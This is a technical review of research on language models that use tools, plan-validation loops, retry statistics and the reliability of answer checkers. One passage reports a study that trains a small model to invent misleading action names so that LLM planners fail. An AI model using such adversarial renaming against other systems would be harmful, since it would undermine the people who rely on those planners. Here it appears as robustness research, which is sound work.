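If models depend on the tools they were trained with, one remedy is to vary those tools. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 kinds of faults, most of them traced to problems that developers had reported in real software. It used 3,522 faulty versions of 199 ordinary requests.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples containing 16 of the 22 faults. The six they left out were runtime errors, in which the first call returns something like a timeout and the model has to try again. The table compares this model with one trained the same way on ordinary examples. Both answered about 64% of the ordinary requests correctly, and the table's figures are the percentage points of accuracy each model lost with each type of fault.

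| Fault | Example | Ordinary training | Varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed wording | Typing errors in the request | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Extra tools | Two tools with the same name | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading names and descriptions | A tool labelled "Budget" that costs more | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Runtime errors (not in training) | The first call times out | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Varied training closed about 27% of the gap for runtime errors, which were not in the training data, but none of the gap for extra tools, which were. So the content of the training examples doesn't fully determine where the training helps.

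The improvement on runtime errors seems to come mostly from the model giving up less often. The model with ordinary training failed 808 times after an error and gave up without making another call in 380 of those cases. The model with varied training failed 702 times and gave up in only about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The scoring rewards trying again even after an authentication error, when telling the user that access has failed may be more sensible.

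Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training on other faults helps with misleading names and descriptions. Accuracy on these was 18.8% after ordinary training. Training only on changed wording and extra tools raised it to 23.0%, while including misleading names in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Training on the other faults alone therefore gave a little over a third of the gain from including misleading names.

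Tajdini and colleagues trained models on two versions of the same tool list. The first replaced the tools' names with neutral labels, and the second used new labels, a new order and inferior copies of each tool. They penalised the model when its choices differed between the two. On faults outside the training data, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 40.6% with ordinary training, 54.2% with varied tool lists and 56.1% with the penalty as well, so most of the gain came from the neutral labels and the variety. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.5-4B were 76.4%, 79.7% and 80.7%.

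The penalty applies only to the choice of tool, and errors in the values hardly changed. Further training with the same penalty also raised AgentLM's score with `find` and `press` to 76.0, but the model still scored zero with swapped names. The researchers address this by keeping a program between the model and the tools that always shows the model neutral labels and converts its calls back to the real names.

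Both experiments trained small models, and using a larger one may not be enough. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, runtime errors lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 38 points and Qwen3-8B's by 29. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini, the only commercial model they tested, fell by 28. The strongest current models may do much better.

### Correct results that models overruled

After a good call, the tool's result is only more text in the prompt, and nothing forces the model to use it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give an example from geometry. The question asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The squared distance is

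x² + (x²/2 − 9)²

which has its lowest value, 17, when x² is 16. A model reasoned its way to 18, ran a program that returned 17, and gave 18 as its final answer.

The researchers had a language model examine more than 32,000 answers from open models that can run Python. The examining model saw the question, the reference solution and everything the answering model had written, including the code and its output. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the answering model's reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in more than half of those conflicts it kept its own conclusion.

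The auditing model also judged whether the code behind each wrong answer had returned the correct result by a correct method. Xu and colleagues call the cases where it had "Tool Ignored", and these made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four sets of problems. The count depends on the auditing model's judgement, and it probably includes some cases where a model accepted the result but copied it incorrectly.

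Their remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it has written. The method takes the probability of the most likely candidate at each of the n tokens in the code and combines these probabilities into a geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For a program of four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80, C is about 0.94. If C is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. If C is lower, as it is here, the sentence tells the model to consider improving the code or changing its reasoning.

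This raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. For the four models with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points on one set, Minerva, but by only 1 to 3 points on MATH-500.

When the researchers set the threshold so low that the model always trusted the tool, accuracy fell significantly. Some of the programs were wrong, and the model's low confidence in them was useful. But a model can also have high confidence in code that misreads the problem. If it mistakes base-9 numerals for decimals, it can write `27 + 62` with very high confidence, and under this method it would then accept 89.

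### Conflicts between tools and memory

Models also answer from memory, meaning what they learned in training, and this can disagree with a tool. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked seven models each question twice. One prompt told the model to use only its memory and the other told it to use only tools. The questions came from well-known tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Here are the results for three of the models, as percentages of all questions:

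| Model | Answers differed | Only the tool answer was right | Only the memory answer was right | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |

No single rule about whether to follow the tool or memory suits all of these models. If we include the questions on which both answers were right, GPT-4o would score about 81% by always following the tool and 77% by always following its memory. QwQ would score about 27% with the tool and 55% from memory.

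A "tool answer" is what the model produced when it had to work through tools, so it reflects any badly chosen tools or wrong values. The comparison is therefore between QwQ's memory and its ability to use tools, and its poor results don't mean that its calculator was broken. Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of resolving the conflicts, such as warning the model about misinformation or supplying extra documents, but none worked reliably.

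A model can also abandon correct knowledge because of a tool result it didn't need. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, gave Qwen3-8B a web search tool, a Python interpreter and a file reader. Its accuracy rose from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools, but fell from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions. They attribute the fall to search results that overrode the model's correct knowledge. Web search isn't deterministic, since its results change, but a model could misuse a fixed database in the same way.

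### A right answer to the wrong question

A model can also rely on a tool too much, by treating the answer to a narrower question as if it settled the original one. For example, a model asked whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n might write a program that tries the first 30 values, see 30 primes and answer yes. The program worked correctly, but the answer is no. The expression gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

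Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka studied this habit in *From Proof to Program* (2025, accepted at ACL 2026). They had seven models attempt 1,000 competition problems, for which Python is useful but not sufficient, with and without a code interpreter. According to a summary by Megagon Labs, where the researchers work, tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but solutions without tools won comparisons of reasoning up to 41.5% more often.

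These two figures come from different models:

| Model | Right answers without tools | Right answers with tools | Comparisons won without tools | Comparisons won with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Average of all seven | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% | 47.6% |

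The 19.3-point gain is o4-mini's. The 41.5% comes from the ratio of 58.6 to 41.4 for GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly with tools. GPT-5 judged these comparisons by choosing the solution with fewer reasoning errors. It preferred the solutions with tools for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which gained the most accuracy from tools. The evidence for weaker reasoning is therefore mixed, and the average difference between the two win rates is less than five points.

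Other measurements support the paper's claim more consistently. With tools, all seven models left out more of the steps in the reference solution. Arithmetic errors became less common with tools, while faulty logic and unjustified assumptions became more common for nearly every model. The researchers also read 70 correct solutions that they had flagged as suspicious based on their measurements, and in 54% of them the model had used computation in place of necessary reasoning.

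Missing steps may not matter to a user who needs only the right number, but they matter more to one who wants to know why the answer holds or has to check it. Adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt to treat code results only as hints improved GPT-4.1's reasoning in the comparisons but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Further training on pairs of better and worse solutions improved its reasoning and kept its accuracy at 27.6%.

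### Should the model decide?

Most systems let the model choose when to call a tool, and models differ greatly in how often they do. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the competition problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. The surrounding program can instead run the tool whenever a fixed rule requires it.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested both designs with small puzzles. In one type, the model sees a table of five candidates, and a candidate qualifies only if every field is YES. One field is NOT_SUPPLIED. The model is told that this means unknown, not false, and that it can look up the value with a single call. It has to name the only qualifying candidate or report that the evidence doesn't establish one.

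Qwen3-32B named a candidate without the necessary evidence in 33 of 512 responses. In one of them, it noted that the missing value could change the result, then treated that value as NO. Gemma 4 31B called the tool all 512 times. Each puzzle ran twice with different random choices of tokens, and 29 of the 31 puzzles that produced Qwen's error did so only once. So a deterministic tool doesn't make the system deterministic if the decision to call it is partly random.

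Bronder then supplied the missing value for the 33 unsupported answers. Qwen withdrew its answer every time the value contradicted it and kept its answer every time the value supported it. A reply of the same length without the value changed nothing. Qwen therefore used the evidence well once it was supplied, unlike the mathematics models that overrode their tools' results. This may be because the lookup supplied a value Qwen lacked, whereas the mathematics models had already reached a different answer.

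In a separate test of 64 puzzles, a program checked each answer and made any necessary lookup the model had skipped. It did this for 21 answers, of which 10 had been wrong and 11 had been right by luck. After the lookups, all 64 answers were right, up from 54.

The rule behind this result would be hard to apply elsewhere. The program decided whether a lookup was necessary by trying every possible value of the missing field and working out the correct answer for each. A program that can do this could solve the puzzle without a language model. For a request in an unfamiliar format, a model would probably have to translate the request for that program first, which brings back the risk of misreading.

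A stricter design always runs the tool and returns its output directly to the user, as a program-aided system does when it prints the interpreter's result. This prevents the model from skipping the tool, overriding its answer or miscopying it. The developer must choose the output format in advance, including any conversion back to base 9.

The disadvantage is that the model can no longer reject a bad result. Let c be the chance that the tool's output is the right answer to the user's problem, k the chance that the model keeps a right output, and s the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Returning the output directly gives an accuracy of c. Letting the model have the last word gives

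c × k + (1 − c) × s

With invented values of 0.95 for c, 0.97 for k and 0.30 for s, returning the tool's result directly is slightly more accurate than letting the model give the final answer, at 95% against 94%. If an unfamiliar format lowers c to 0.70, letting the model give the final answer is more accurate, at 77% against 70%.

That advantage depends on s staying at 0.30. If the model misread the base-9 numerals as decimals when it wrote the call, it will probably misread them again when it checks the result, so 89 will seem correct. With s at 0.05, letting the model decide gives 69%, and direct return is again slightly better.

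## If a checker rejects wrong outputs, can the model recover by trying again?

Retrying works well when each attempt has a fair chance of success, but an unfamiliar format can greatly reduce that chance. In tests from 2024, up to 15 rounds with a plan validator raised GPT-4's score from 40% to 87% on ordinary Blocksworld problems, but only from 4% to 8% on disguised ones. Newer models recover more often, though not reliably. When random words replaced the usual names, three attempts raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 56% to 80% and o4-mini's from 44% to 52%.

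### The generate-and-check loop

The loop needs a model, a checker and a small program that passes text between them. For planning problems, it works like this:

1. The program puts the problem into a prompt, and the model writes a plan.
2. The validator starts from the initial facts and takes the actions in order. If an action's conditions all hold, it updates the facts and moves on. If one is missing, it stops and returns an error message with the action and the missing condition.
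3. If every action was possible, the validator checks whether the goal is now true.
4. The system delivers an accepted plan. After a rejection, it adds the failed plan and the error message to the prompt and asks the model for another plan, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Here is how the loop might go on the small disguised problem from earlier, in which A starts on B and the goal is to have B on A:

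| Attempt | Plan | Validator's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack B. Overcome B from A. | Rejected: "attack B" requires province B, which is missing. |
| 2 | Feast A from B. Attack B. Overcome B from A. | Rejected: "attack B" requires harmony, which is missing. |
| 3 | Feast A from B. Succumb A. Attack B. Overcome B from A. | Accepted. |

In ordinary words, B isn't clear in the first plan and the hand is full in the second. The messages contain no advice on how to fix the plan, so the model still has to work out that "succumb" restores harmony.

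### Why new names don't affect the validator

To check "attack B", the validator looks up the conditions for "attack" in a file of rules and searches the current facts for each one. It only tests whether symbols match. If someone replaces "pick up" with "attack" everywhere, and gives every other action and fact its own new name, each search has the same result, so the validator accepts a renamed plan exactly when it would have accepted the original. Debnath and colleagues relied on this to rename a growing share of the vocabulary without changing the possible moves or the shortest plans.

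The new names have to be distinct. If "clear" and "on the table" both became "province", a block on the table with another on top of it would count as clear, and the validator would let the hand pick it up. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, prevented this by removing duplicate names and running a solver on each renamed problem. The validator's file also needs the same new names as the prompt, or the validator will reject every plan for containing unknown actions.

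The validator accepts only plans in a fixed notation, so the model's formatting can still cause problems. Because o1-preview did not always keep to the requested format, Valmeekam and colleagues used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite its plans before checking them.

### How many attempts it takes

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of being right, whatever happened in the earlier ones. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

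1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt is independent and has probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one correct output in ten attempts is 97% when p is 0.3 but less than 10% when p is 0.01. Reaching 97% at p = 0.01 would take about 355 attempts.

If the checker is sound and its specification is right, every accepted plan is right in both cases, and only coverage changes. If an unfamiliar format lowered p from 0.3 to 0.01, this system's answers would be just as trustworthy, but it would hardly ever answer.

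In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), too, the checkers make the system sound, but it can find a solution only if the model can generate one.

### A checker that accepts some wrong outputs

Many checkers are less dependable than a plan validator. A set of software tests, for example, can miss a bug. Suppose a checker accepts every right output and also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are right is then

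p / (p + f × (1 − p))

When the checker accepts 2% of wrong outputs (f = 2%) and 80% of the model's attempts are right (p = 0.8), 99.5% of accepted answers are right. If only 5% of attempts are right (p = 0.05), that share falls to 72%, because the checker receives 19 wrong outputs for every right one instead of one wrong output for every four right ones. To bring the share back to 99.5%, the checker would have to accept no more than about one in 3,800 wrong outputs.

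More attempts don't help with this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance that the system delivers a right answer within k attempts:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. The second factor approaches 1 as k grows, but a/s stays the same and sets a ceiling. With p = 0.05 and f = 2%, a is 0.05 and s is 0.069, which gives these results:

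| Attempts allowed | Problems with an accepted answer | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 51.1% | 37.0% | 14.1% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 72.4% | 27.5% |

More attempts increase the number of right and wrong answers in the same proportion. A user who prefers no answer to a wrong one may therefore be better off with fewer attempts.

When some problems are harder than others, the share of accepted answers that are right falls with more attempts. Suppose p is 0.8 for half of the problems and 0.05 for the other half. About 97% of accepted answers are right after one attempt, 90% after ten, and 86% after 100. Answers to the easy problems are mostly accepted early, so later acceptances come almost entirely from the hard ones.

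*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines repeated attempts to write programs that pass unit tests. With a penalty for each wrong program that passed, further attempts soon brought little benefit and then did harm.

### Attempts that repeat the same mistake

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is also too optimistic about coverage, because it assumes that every attempt on every problem has the same chance of success. Iyengar gives an example from MATH, the set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, gets 27% of its attempts right on average, so the formula predicts that it will solve 96% of the problems within ten attempts, but it actually solves 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems and gets others right most of the time, so many of its extra attempts go to problems it has already solved or has almost no chance of solving.

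Switching to another model may not help much either. Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two models' success rates.

Even if a model has only a very small chance of being right, it can recover with a very large number of attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers per problem and found that the right answer to many problems appeared only rarely. With enough samples, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer for 98% of the MATH problems. But the most common answer was right only 43% of the time, so the system needs a good checker to find the rare right ones.

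Attempts can also depend on each other because the prompt contains the earlier failures. The error messages don't always help. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a chess system in which a small model kept repeating invalid moves despite the feedback. After three unreadable replies in a row, the system deleted all the feedback and started again from the original prompt.

Longer error messages can do harm. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) uses a loop in which a model proposes statements about a program and a checker tries to prove them. When the checker disproved a statement, adding the full details of the counterexample to the prompt didn't improve the results and often made them worse, especially with smaller models. A short list of the disproved statements worked just as well.

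### GPT-4 and o1 in the loop

Much of the early work on these loops comes from a group at Arizona State University. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) named the LLM-Modulo design, in which the model suggests plans and external checkers, which the paper calls critics, accept or reject them. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), an early version of this system solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, a delivery task, but only about 10% of problems in disguised Blocksworld.

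Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, varied the feedback to find out which part of the loop helped. GPT-4 attempted 100 ordinary and 100 disguised problems, and a validator called VAL decided when to stop. In some versions, GPT-4 saw its earlier plans and the feedback on them. In others, it got the original prompt again each time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

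| Method | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 4 |
| 15 rounds, feedback only that the plan was wrong | 60 | 10 |
| 15 rounds, feedback on the first error | 87 | 8 |
| 15 rounds, feedback on every error | 83 | 6 |
| 15 fresh attempts, no feedback | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh attempts, no feedback | 72 | 14 |

GPT-4 solved 9% of the disguised problems within 15 attempts and 14% within 25. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, it would have solved 46% and 64%. Its chance of solving most of these problems on a given attempt must therefore have been far below 4%.

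Stechly and colleagues conclude that feedback matters little and that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a sound checker. This fits the results on the disguised problems, where the differences between methods are small enough to be chance, but it fits the ordinary problems less well. On those, GPT-4 solved 27 more problems when it was told the first error than when it was told only that the plan was wrong. Perhaps GPT-4 could respond to a message that a block wasn't clear by working out how to clear it, but couldn't work out how to bring about "province B" in the disguised version.

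Later the same year, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues tested o1-preview in a loop with a checker in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). Its score on large Blocksworld problems, which need at least 20 steps, rose from 24% to 98%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it rose from 13% to 44%. These problems were difficult because of their length or structure. All five tasks in the loop experiments used their usual names, so the results don't show how much retrying would help o1-preview with unfamiliar ones.

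### Newer models with misleading names

The test by Obadinma and Zhu (November 2026) fills some of this gap. It uses DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both from 2025. The names in each problem were either the ordinary ones, random English words, or names invented by a small language model that the researchers trained to make planners fail. The invented names are a harsher test than most unfamiliar formats. Each model had either one attempt or up to three, with a validator's feedback after each failure.

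The table shows the percentage of Blocksworld problems solved. The last column applies the formula for independent attempts to the one-attempt score.

| Model and names | One attempt | Up to three attempts | Formula for three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, ordinary | 89 | 92 | over 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1, random words | 56 | 80 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, adversarial | 33 | 76 | 70 |
| o4-mini, ordinary | 92 | 96 | over 99 |
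| o4-mini, random words | 44 | 52 | 82 |
| o4-mini, adversarial | 40 | 44 | 78 |

With the adversarial names, DeepSeek-R1 did better than three independent attempts would have, so the error messages must have given it useful information. o4-mini gained very little from two more attempts.

DeepSeek-R1 doesn't always make better use of feedback than o4-mini. In a second task, which required picking up a key and unlocking a door, o4-mini improved from 57% to 85% with random words, while DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 73% to 75%. With adversarial names, both models still failed on about 70% of these problems after three attempts.

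A checker can also test each action as the model takes it, instead of testing the whole plan. When DeepSeek-R1 saw the result of every action before choosing the next, it solved 53% of the door problems with adversarial names, compared with 27% in the three-attempt loop. But in Blocksworld this method solved only 16%, compared with the loop's 76%. A wrong move in Blocksworld can bury a block that the model needs later. The method also did worse than the loop with ordinary names, so the adversarial names aren't the only cause of the gap.

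Obadinma and Zhu also tested a system in which the model writes a program for a formal planner. With DeepSeek-R1, it solved 98% of the door problems with ordinary names and 3% with adversarial ones. That 3% is lower than the 14% DeepSeek-R1 solved by planning directly in one attempt. The planner isn't sensitive to names, so the likely cause of the failures is the model's translation of the problems into programs.

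Changing how the model approaches the problem may help more than extra attempts. When asked to guess the ordinary meaning of each strange name from the rules, DeepSeek-R1 got most of them right, even for names that had made its plans fail. It then solved a large share of the problems when they were rewritten with its guesses. It could work out what the names meant and it could plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. Rewriting the problem raises p, so every later attempt is more likely to succeed.

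### A language model as the checker

Many tasks have no plan validator, so developers often ask a language model to check the answers. Stechly and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 judge 500 disguised plans, some correct and some deliberately wrong. In a group of 100 correct plans, it accepted three.

GPT-4 judged 79.6% of the 500 plans correctly. Only 103 of the plans were right, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 79.4%. GPT-4 accepted five plans, and two of those were wrong.

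When GPT-4 checked its own plans and tried again after rejecting them, it solved none of the 100 disguised problems, although it had solved four with a single attempt at each. It rejected its own correct plans and replaced them with wrong ones. It was a better checker on ordinary Blocksworld, where it accepted 78 of 100 correct plans, and trying again raised its score from 40% to 55%.

A year later, a different prompt gave much better results. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to check its own plans the way a validator does. For each action, it had to look up the conditions, check whether they held and write down the resulting situation. It did this five times for each plan and took a vote. Here are the percentages of problems solved with up to ten rounds of checking:

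| Problems | No checking | Gemini checks | Validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blocksworld | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

On the disguised problems, Gemini produced as many correct plans when it checked its own work as when the validator checked it. Most problems stayed unsolved either way, so the main weakness was in writing the plans rather than checking them.

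Much of the improvement came from the detailed instructions. On a larger set of ordinary problems, the loop reached 79.5% when Gemini had the rules and step-by-step instructions, but only 57.5% when the prompt just asked for a careful evaluation. Gemini scored 56% with no checking.

Despite the equal scores, the validator is a more useful checker than Gemini. It never accepts a wrong plan, so the user knows when the system has failed. Gemini accepts some wrong plans, which the user then receives marked as correct. Bohnet and colleagues found that this was Gemini's most common mistake as a checker and that it very rarely rejected correct plans, the opposite of GPT-4's behavior on disguised plans.

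A vote among several checks may not prevent this. Iyengar reports that at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH. A vote reinforces the majority's judgment, even when it is wrong. Voting makes accepted answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions.

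### Do stronger models still need a checker?

In their 2024 study of o1-preview, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that systems in safety-critical settings need guarantees, which a model alone can't give. Their evidence includes a test on 100 Blocksworld problems that have no solution. The model recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote a complete plan for 54. When the names were random strings, it recognised 16 and wrote a plan for 79. A validator would reject all of these plans.

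The loop would still not show that the problems are impossible. It would run until it reached its limit, as it does on a solvable problem that the model can't handle. To prove that no plan exists, a program has to rule out every possible plan, as some conventional planners can.

Corrêa and colleagues provide the best evidence that stronger models make the retry loop less necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360 tasks with random names in a single attempt. At that success rate, a system needs few retries or none.

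A better model can also be a better use of money than more attempts. At the prices Valmeekam and colleagues report, 25 attempts by GPT-4 at each of 100 problems would have cost about $45, and one attempt at each by o1-preview cost about $42. On disguised Blocksworld, 25 attempts by GPT-4 solved 14% of the problems and one attempt by o1-preview solved 53%. This comparison is rough, because the two tests used different numbers of problems and o1-preview reasons for longer when the names are strange. It also may not hold for other tasks. In a case study in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam et al., 2025), other ways of spending the same money did just as well as o1.

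These results weaken the case for retrying much more than the case for checking. Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through VAL, because a language model's plans aren't guaranteed to be valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on more than a third of the tasks with random names, and without a validator a user couldn't have reliably told which ones. A single check also takes far less compute than generating a plan.

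For the planning problems in these experiments, a conventional planner would usually be a better choice than a loop or a stronger model. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all 600 of the small Blocksworld problems in about a quarter of a second each, whatever names the problems used. It needs a complete formal description of the problem, but so does the validator. The loop is more useful when someone can write a checker but no efficient solver exists, or when a checker covers only some of the requirements.

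A stronger model gives an imperfect checker fewer wrong outputs to catch, which raises the share of accepted answers that are right. But its wrong outputs can also be harder to catch. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that the tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when more capable models wrote them.

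## Do answer checkers recognise a correct answer written in an unexpected form?

Rule-based answer checkers seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones because of how the model wrote them. On mathematics problems, three widely used checkers accepted 86% to 93% of one model's correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58%. Checkers that use a language model can recognise more unusual forms, but they usually accept more wrong answers.

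An answer checker compares the model's answer with a reference answer, so it has to determine whether two different texts mean the same thing. A plan validator avoids this problem because it runs the plan.

### Three steps and one half

An answer checker first extracts the final answer from the model's response. It then normalises that answer and the reference answer, rewriting both in a standard style, for example by removing units and spaces. Finally, it compares them as text, numbers or algebraic expressions.

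*Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a typical checker for MATH, a set of competition problems with answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. The checker extracts the contents of the last `\boxed{}`, the command that models usually put around a final answer. If there is no box, it looks for the phrase "the final answer is". It then normalises the model's answer and the correct answer in two ways and accepts a match in either. If neither matches, it compares them as numbers with a tolerance of one millionth. If that fails too, an algebra program subtracts one answer from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. This step is limited to five seconds because some expressions take extremely long to simplify.

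Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, which is LaTeX for one half. Here is how simpler checkers could reject a correct answer at each step:

| Model's answer | What goes wrong | Step |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is 0.5. | The checker looks for a box and finds none | Extraction |
| `\boxed{\dfrac{1}{2}}` | The checker has no rule that `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction, means the same as `\frac` | Normalisation |
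| `\boxed{50\%}` | The checker deletes the percent sign and keeps 50 | Normalisation |
| `\boxed{1/2}` or `\boxed{0.5}` | The checker compares only the text | Comparison |

A looser extraction rule can instead make a checker accept wrong answers. A checker that always takes the last number in a response will extract 2 from `\frac{1}{2}` and accept one half as the answer to a problem whose answer is 2. *Entropy Regularization* leaves this rule out of its checker because any digit in the reasoning might happen to match the reference.

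*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three extraction rules on the same set of outputs. A strict rule that required a marker before the answer found 1,159 correct answers, and a rule that took the last number found 1,192. A third rule, with looser patterns, found only 720 because it often picked up numbers from the middle of a calculation.

Small differences like these once distorted a widely used public ranking. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that the ranking's old checker required every model to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." It couldn't read `100%`, and it rejected `k = 1` when the reference was 1. Hugging Face replaced it with a new checker, Math-Verify, and re-marked all 3,751 models on 1,324 hard MATH problems. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. The DeepSeek models'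 scores almost tripled, because they usually put their answers in boxes, a very common format that the old checker couldn't read.

Checkers can also misread the reference answer. He, Liu and colleagues compared five rule-based checkers in their *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). One lost the exponent when it read a², and another sometimes stalled. They chose Math-Verify, but found that parsing a reference answer directly could change the expression, so they wrapped every reference in `\boxed{}` first.

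### An audit with 307,420 verdicts

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers by fixed rules to find out which forms cause false rejections. Some rules can't change the meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`. If a checker accepts the original answer but not such a rewrite, it has made a false rejection, and nobody needs to judge the case by hand. Other rules change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to the answer, and these test for false acceptances. The study used 43 rules and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

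Two of the four checkers were Math-Verify with different settings. The third, a string normaliser, standardised the text of both answers and compared them. The fourth compared the answers as text, then as numbers, then by algebra.

| Checker | Accepted, forms it should handle | Accepted, all equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87% |
| Text, numbers, algebra | 87.3% | 87% |
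| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 42% |

Xin's percentages, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, each leave out the forms that Xin judged the checker doesn't claim to handle, so the inputs weren't quite identical, although Xin describes them that way. The last column counts all 31,266 equivalent rewrites for every checker, using Xin's breakdown by type of rewrite. On this count, the string normaliser loses its lead because it rejected every rewritten set and every fraction that wasn't in lowest terms. The gap between the best and worst checkers is still very large. The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a benchmark score can depend on a setting that papers rarely mention.

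The checker with three kinds of comparison never rejected an equivalent rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them, mostly because it couldn't parse the expression. A training program or benchmark would normally count these answers as wrong, and fixing this requires a better parser.

Hugging Face had earlier reported that a checker recognised about 94% of reference answers when it compared each one with itself, and attributed the failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. But in Xin's audit, spaces, line breaks and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting and 74.1% in its plain-expression setting. Both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it with a full stop at the end.

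These shares are high partly because half of the equivalent rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation. But the default setting rejected 37% of those rewrites and only about 3% of the others, so it does handle spacing and punctuation changes worse. Fixing this would raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to almost 99%. The plain-expression setting rejected other rewrites nearly as often as those that changed only spacing or punctuation, so the same fix would still leave 12% of the equivalent forms rejected.

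The audit can't measure how many correct answers a checker rejects in practice, because models don't produce all these forms equally often. For example, a model that never ends a boxed answer with a full stop loses no marks if the checker can't handle one.

### Off by one in ten thousand

The three-stage checker also made a false acceptance that depended entirely on the size of the answer. When it compares an answer *a* with a reference *r* as numbers, it accepts if

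|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

The tolerance is relative, so the allowed difference grows with the reference answer. This makes sense for measurements and rounded decimals. For a reference of 500, the allowed difference is 0.05, so 501 fails, but for a reference of 10,000 it is 1, so 10,001 passes.

Xin tested answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all 1,081 whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was larger. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

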